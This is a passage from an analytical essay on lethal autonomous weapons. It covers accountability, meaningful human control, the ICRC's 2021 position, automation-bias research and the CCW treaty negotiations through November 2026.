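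The reply refutes the claim that nobody can ever be blamed, but possible error is foreseeable with every weapon, so whether the commander deserves blame depends on how likely the error was and how good the reasons were for taking the risk. It may also be wrong to look only at the commander. If each launch carried the 15% risk in the example, and the launches were independent, the chance of at least one strike beside civilians would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, over ten launches and more than 99% over thirty. A general who approved thirty launches would know that at least one such strike was almost certain, which no individual commander knew. That might not establish a war crime, which concerns particular attacks, but it is a good reason to blame the general.

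Accidents for which no one is to blame already happen in war. The United States has called some of them "sometimes tragic and unavoidable". Theorists of "normal accidents" hold that complex, tightly connected systems will eventually produce them, however careful people are. If an accidental strike was unforeseeable and everyone took proper care, it is not unjust that no one is held responsible. But this reasoning cannot excuse a state that chooses a weapon it knows to be accident-prone.

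These replies leave a narrower gap than the one Sparrow described, mainly reckless and negligent killings that international criminal law does not clearly cover. States could close much of this gap by making such conduct a crime in their own law, without requiring a human to control each strike. Accountability therefore supports Durham's call for human control less directly than the need for human judgement does, and it does so mainly on grounds of fairness to the person blamed.

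### What states agreed in 2019

In November 2019 the CCW's member states endorsed eleven guiding principles, which Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin reproduce in full in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Under principle (b), humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states should consider this across a weapon's whole life cycle. Principle (d) calls for a responsible chain of human command. The Arms Control Association reports that states at the same meeting could not agree to start formal work on a legal instrument.

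Both sides could accept principle (b) because it committed them to very little, and no state was proposing to hold machines responsible. The principle does not specify who should be held accountable, for what, or how much control that person needs. Supporters of a treaty could read it as a reason for new rules, while opponents could reply that existing law and military discipline already satisfied it. States also adopted the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". They found it harder to agree on control. The United States insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the expert group's 2019 report, over objections from Brazil and others.

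The statement that accountability "cannot" pass to a machine is also ambiguous. It may mean only that no machine can be guilty, which leaves open the possibility that nobody is. In its *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, sees some use in principle (d), because under that principle any accountability gap is a failure of human management rather than an inevitable result of technology. But the group warns that institutions could give a weapon so much freedom that its commander is formally accountable without being reasonably responsible for the outcome. The principles do not address this problem, which is close to Docherty's worry about unfairness.

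### Durham on prosecution and restraint

Durham had modest expectations of criminal courts. In the dragons post on the ICRC's blog, she writes that lawyers are outraged that decades of work on enforcement and prosecutions "hasn't revolutionized behaviour". She still thinks it is important to focus on violations and accountability, but says people often overlook the everyday occasions when fighters obey the law.

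Durham cites the ICRC's study *Roots of Restraint*, which she says confirms that training fighters reinforces respect for IHL. The study also examines how formal and informal norms shape fighters' conduct. She wants a better understanding of socialisation, the process by which a group comes to accept such norms, so that the ICRC can adapt its work.

Durham does not apply the study to machines, so the following inferences are not hers. If norms restrain soldiers more than the fear of trial does, replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons could remove a restraint that works before anyone commits a crime. Software cannot feel shame in front of comrades, but norms within a unit can also encourage atrocities such as revenge killings, and software cannot be drawn into those either. Training can still influence the people who set target profiles and launch the weapons.

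Her doubts about prosecution also weaken the claim that an accountability gap would remove an important deterrent, because prosecution may never have deterred much. They do not affect the case for retribution, or the interest of victims' families in learning who decided to launch the weapon and why.

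## Human control and the limits it implies for weapons

A commander who judges a launch lawful is predicting what the weapon will hit. A weapon that can then drift over another town, or strike a kind of target the commander never considered, can carry out an attack the commander did not judge. Blaming the commander for that attack would also be unfair. Durham left this link between judgement, responsibility and control unstated. It gives control a fairly definite purpose, which is to keep the weapon's effects within what a person judged.

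### What control consists of

The fullest account from Durham's time as director is *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which Boulanin, Davison and colleagues wrote for the ICRC and SIPRI in June 2020. It describes three kinds of measure. Armed forces can restrict the weapon's targets, running time and area, manage its surroundings (for example, by keeping civilians out), and ensure that a person can supervise and intervene.

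All of these depend on predictability, which differs from reliability. A weapon may recognise tanks correctly in 98% of tests and still be unpredictable in a street full of tractors and burning cars. The user needs to know both how the weapon behaves and what it is likely to encounter.

Limits on the area and duration of a weapon's operation reduce what it is likely to encounter. Suppose unexpected civilian vehicles arrive independently, at an average rate of 0.02 per square kilometre per hour. A weapon active over 20 square kilometres for one hour will encounter 0.4 of them on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. If the commander cuts the area to 5 square kilometres and the time to 15 minutes, the average falls to 0.025 and the chance to about 2.5%. A limit on scale, meaning the number of strikes, restricts how often the weapon can repeat a mistake, but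 does not make the first mistake less likely.

To supervise a weapon, a person needs a working communications link to it, enough information, and enough time to act on that information. Armies often want autonomous weapons because an enemy may jam the link, so the ability to stop a weapon remotely is least dependable in the situations where autonomy is most useful. Human control then depends more on the other limits.

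These measures are less controversial than the phrase "human control". In 2023 the CCW's expert group, which works by consensus, endorsed limits on target types, duration and geographical scope, along with operator training, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

### "Meaningful" control and "appropriate" judgement

The campaign group Article 36 introduced "meaningful human control" in 2013, in a paper on British policy. Richard Moyes of Article 36 later derived the phrase from two cases that he thought most people would reject: a machine that applies force with no human control, and a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation. His conditions for such control were predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with the ability to intervene, and accountability.

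The United States uses a different standard. Since 2012, Pentagon Directive 3000.09 has required weapon designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The January 2023 revision kept those words. In a 2018 paper for the CCW, the United States explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. Under the directive, a weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But the directive prohibits no category of weapon, and because it is departmental policy, the Pentagon can change it without anyone else's consent.

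Someone can exercise judgement once, before launch, whereas control suggests continuing power over the weapon afterwards. In practice the two standards overlap, because the US limits on time and area are also elements of control. They differ most over weapons that nobody can recall, which the US standard can allow more easily.

The diplomatic gap has narrowed since 2019, when the United States had "human control" removed as a stand-alone phrase from the expert group's report. In September 2026, at a preparatory meeting for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the US delegation praised the group for explaining why "control and human judgment" were necessary. The word order may matter, because "human" here clearly covers only judgement, which leaves room to argue that software may supply some of the control. In the group's December 2025 draft, which had "context-appropriate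 human judgement and control", "human" naturally covers both nouns. The ICRC has moved towards the campaigners, and in November 2026 it urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force", a phrase that Durham's 2019 post did not use.

### The ICRC's position of May 2021

In May 2021, while Durham was director, the ICRC recommended that states adopt new binding rules. The position in ICRC (2021) has three parts:

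1. Prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
2. Prohibit autonomous weapons that are designed or used to apply force against people.
3. Restrict all others, through limits on targets, duration, area, scale and situations of use, and through requirements for supervision, timely intervention and deactivation.

The first part follows closely from existing law. Additional Protocol I already prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires, and an attacker cannot limit effects that nobody can anticipate. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) likewise describes a similar clause in the July 2026 draft as putting the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into operation.

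The third part goes further than the law, because the ICRC wants to confine these weapons to objects that are military by nature. That would rule out some targets that the Protocol allows, such as a civilian bus while it is carrying troops. The bus might return to civilian service before the weapon strikes, but a short enough attack could avoid that danger. The restriction would therefore forbid some attacks without this danger, just as a speed limit binds drivers who could safely go faster. This is a reasonable way to make law, but a state can accept the whole Protocol and still reject the restriction.

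### Why people should not be targets

The ban on targeting people has both legal and ethical grounds. Legally, the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. A soldier can become protected within seconds by surrendering or collapsing from a wound. The ICRC adds that armed groups might acquire the weapons and that police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary.

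This is strong evidence of risk, but it does not by itself justify the ban "in all circumstances" that the ICRC proposes. A weapon that guards a marked minefield with no civilians for miles around would present less risk, and better sensors might reduce it further.

Much of the rest of the argument is ethical. In its 2018 ethics paper, which it quotes in its 2021 position, the ICRC raises three concerns that it says might together rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons: the loss of human agency in decisions to use force, the diffusion of moral responsibility, and the loss of human dignity. The argument from agency is that killing is a moral decision, and only a being that can understand what a death means can make it. The argument from dignity is that the weapon treats the victim as a pattern of heat and movement, and nobody considers whether this person should die.

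An obvious objection is that artillery also kills people without anyone considering them individually. A gunner who shells a trench knows nothing about the people in it, and few would say that shelling them respects their dignity. Defenders can answer that the gunner at least decided to fire on people in that place at that time. This answer supports the argument from agency more than the argument from dignity, because the person in the trench receives no more consideration when a gunner fires than when an autonomous weapon does.

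Dignity also does not fit the distinction the ICRC draws between people and objects, because objects such as tanks can have people inside. The ICRC itself quotes Boulanin and colleagues, who note that similar concerns "could also be raised" about inhabited aircraft, vehicles and buildings. The legal argument explains the distinction better, since a tank's legal status changes less easily than a soldier's. The ban is more convincing as a legal precaution supported by moral concerns than as a deduction from dignity alone.

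### Whether control can be law

Humanitarian law already relies on vague words, such as "excessive" and "feasible", and armed forces train people to apply them. Some critics still think "control" is too vague for a legal rule. Its vagueness becomes a serious problem when a treaty contains the word but none of the measures that specify what it requires. The ICRC had this worry about the July 2026 draft and asked states to keep the four specific measures listed under human judgement and control. According to the UN transcript, Panama regretted after the September session that the adopted report lacked some of the practical guidance on how to apply these measures.

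States could write rules about weapons' effects instead of arguing over which weapons count as autonomous. Anyone who used a weapon whose effects could not be anticipated and limited would break the rule, whatever software it contained. The rule would not become outdated when the technology changed, and a manufacturer could not escape it by relabelling a product. But a weapon's effects become fully visible only in use, which is too late for a rule about design. A ban on weapons that target people also needs a definition of the weapons it covers.

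The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterised lethal autonomous weapons as combinations of weapons and technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. In September, according to a UN transcript, the expert group's chair explained that a system's capabilities mattered, not the purpose of its design. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets, such as one enemy formation identified by the attackers, from a class of targets from which the system makes its own choice. A weapon that searches an area for "tanks" would fall within the definition, but one that attacks a particular column chosen by its users might not, even if it decides which tank to hit first.

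Russia and the United States, among others, argue that existing law is enough, as Reuters reported in ThePrint in March 2026. Russia told the September meeting that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should decide what form it takes. This creates a difficulty for the ICRC, because the stronger its case that existing law already requires human judgement over each attack, the less a treaty would add on that point.

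The ICRC's best answer is that states accept the same rules but read them differently. The United States can approve a launch that the ICRC would reject, and both can cite the duty to take precautions. Austria warned in September that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. According to UN records, Türkiye stated that references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard. It also noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and would not acknowledge that the report's formulations reflect customary law that binds every state. The United States is not a party either. An argument based on the Protocol's wording therefore applies to some important military powers only as far as they accept the same rules as customary law. A new treaty could settle such disputes, but only among the states that joined it.

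### When a person only approves

Decision-support systems fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, even when the person who approves their output contributes very little. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published interviews with intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that they said had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although the army knew the program was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools for analysts.

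If the officers' account is right, one person could approve 180 targets in an hour, about 18 of them wrongly marked, and checking each target's sex would catch few of those errors. Although a person approved every strike, the process resembles the second case Moyes wanted to exclude.

Automation bias is psychologists' term for relying too heavily on a machine's advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Half had a computer aid that was usually but not always right, and everyone had gauges that they knew to be accurate. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while those without it missed only 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

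The percentages come from students using a simulator, so they should not carry over directly to officers selecting targets. But a Patriot crew made a comparable error in March 2003, when their system classified a British Tornado as an incoming missile and they fired, killing both airmen.

Adding a second person may not reduce these errors. In a later experiment by the same researchers and a colleague, two-person crews made them as often as people working alone. Training about the bias reduced how often people wrongly followed instructions, but not how often they missed events. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to over-reliance, while those with the least were slightly averse to AI. A short introductory course on AI might therefore make an operator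 more likely to over-rely on it.

A 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick supports Durham's pairing of control with responsibility. Participants made fewer such errors when they expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability may therefore improve control as well as depend on it. It would improve control only if officers expected questions about their approvals and had enough time and independent information to disagree with the machine.

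### The treaty talks from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, the year after Durham left, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric jointly called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. That November, the CCW's members took a more cautious step and asked the expert group to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). The group could therefore write rules even though members had not agreed that the rules would be binding.

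The group met for 30 days over three years. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By July 2026 the draft banned weapons with uncontrollable effects and required human judgement and control. It did not ban targeting people, and it no longer limited targets to objects military by nature, as the December version had. The ICRC wanted both rules added but still considered the text good enough to start negotiations.

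The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". The expert group adopted its report on 4 September, after further cuts. The United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). That requirement would have addressed hurried approval most directly. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found the report incomplete but sufficient for launching negotiations.

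States set out what they wanted next at the preparatory meeting the following week. Türkiye's position comes from the expert group's final day.

| State | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiate a protocol now; humans must always remain in control |
| South Africa | A clear mandate to negotiate, within the CCW |
| Switzerland | A binding instrument, possibly combined with political commitments |
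| France | Could support negotiations, but would accept another mandate that wins consensus |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate with broad support |
| China | A mutually acceptable mandate, reached by consensus |
| India | More deliberation and exchange of practice; no stigma on new technology |
| United States | Several more years of work on how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges of practice |
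| Russia | No new restrictions; continued discussion |
| Türkiye | The group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty |

The Review Conference met in Geneva in the third week of November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations, and by midweek Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

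Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night from the viewpoint of a treaty advocate. The proposed protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the verb and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference was gone.

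States therefore agreed to develop an instrument by 2028, but did not commit to making it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" while conceding that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The decision moves beyond listing elements towards drafting an instrument. But the 2026 deadline has passed without a treaty, and the states that opposed binding rules can still block them in 2028.

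Løvold concludes that supporters must now look outside the CCW. They have precedents in the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty, which like-minded states concluded without several major military powers. South Africa, which wants negotiations, and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums. On 24 November, Spoljaric argued before the UN Security Council, where Russia and the United States also hold vetoes, that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026).
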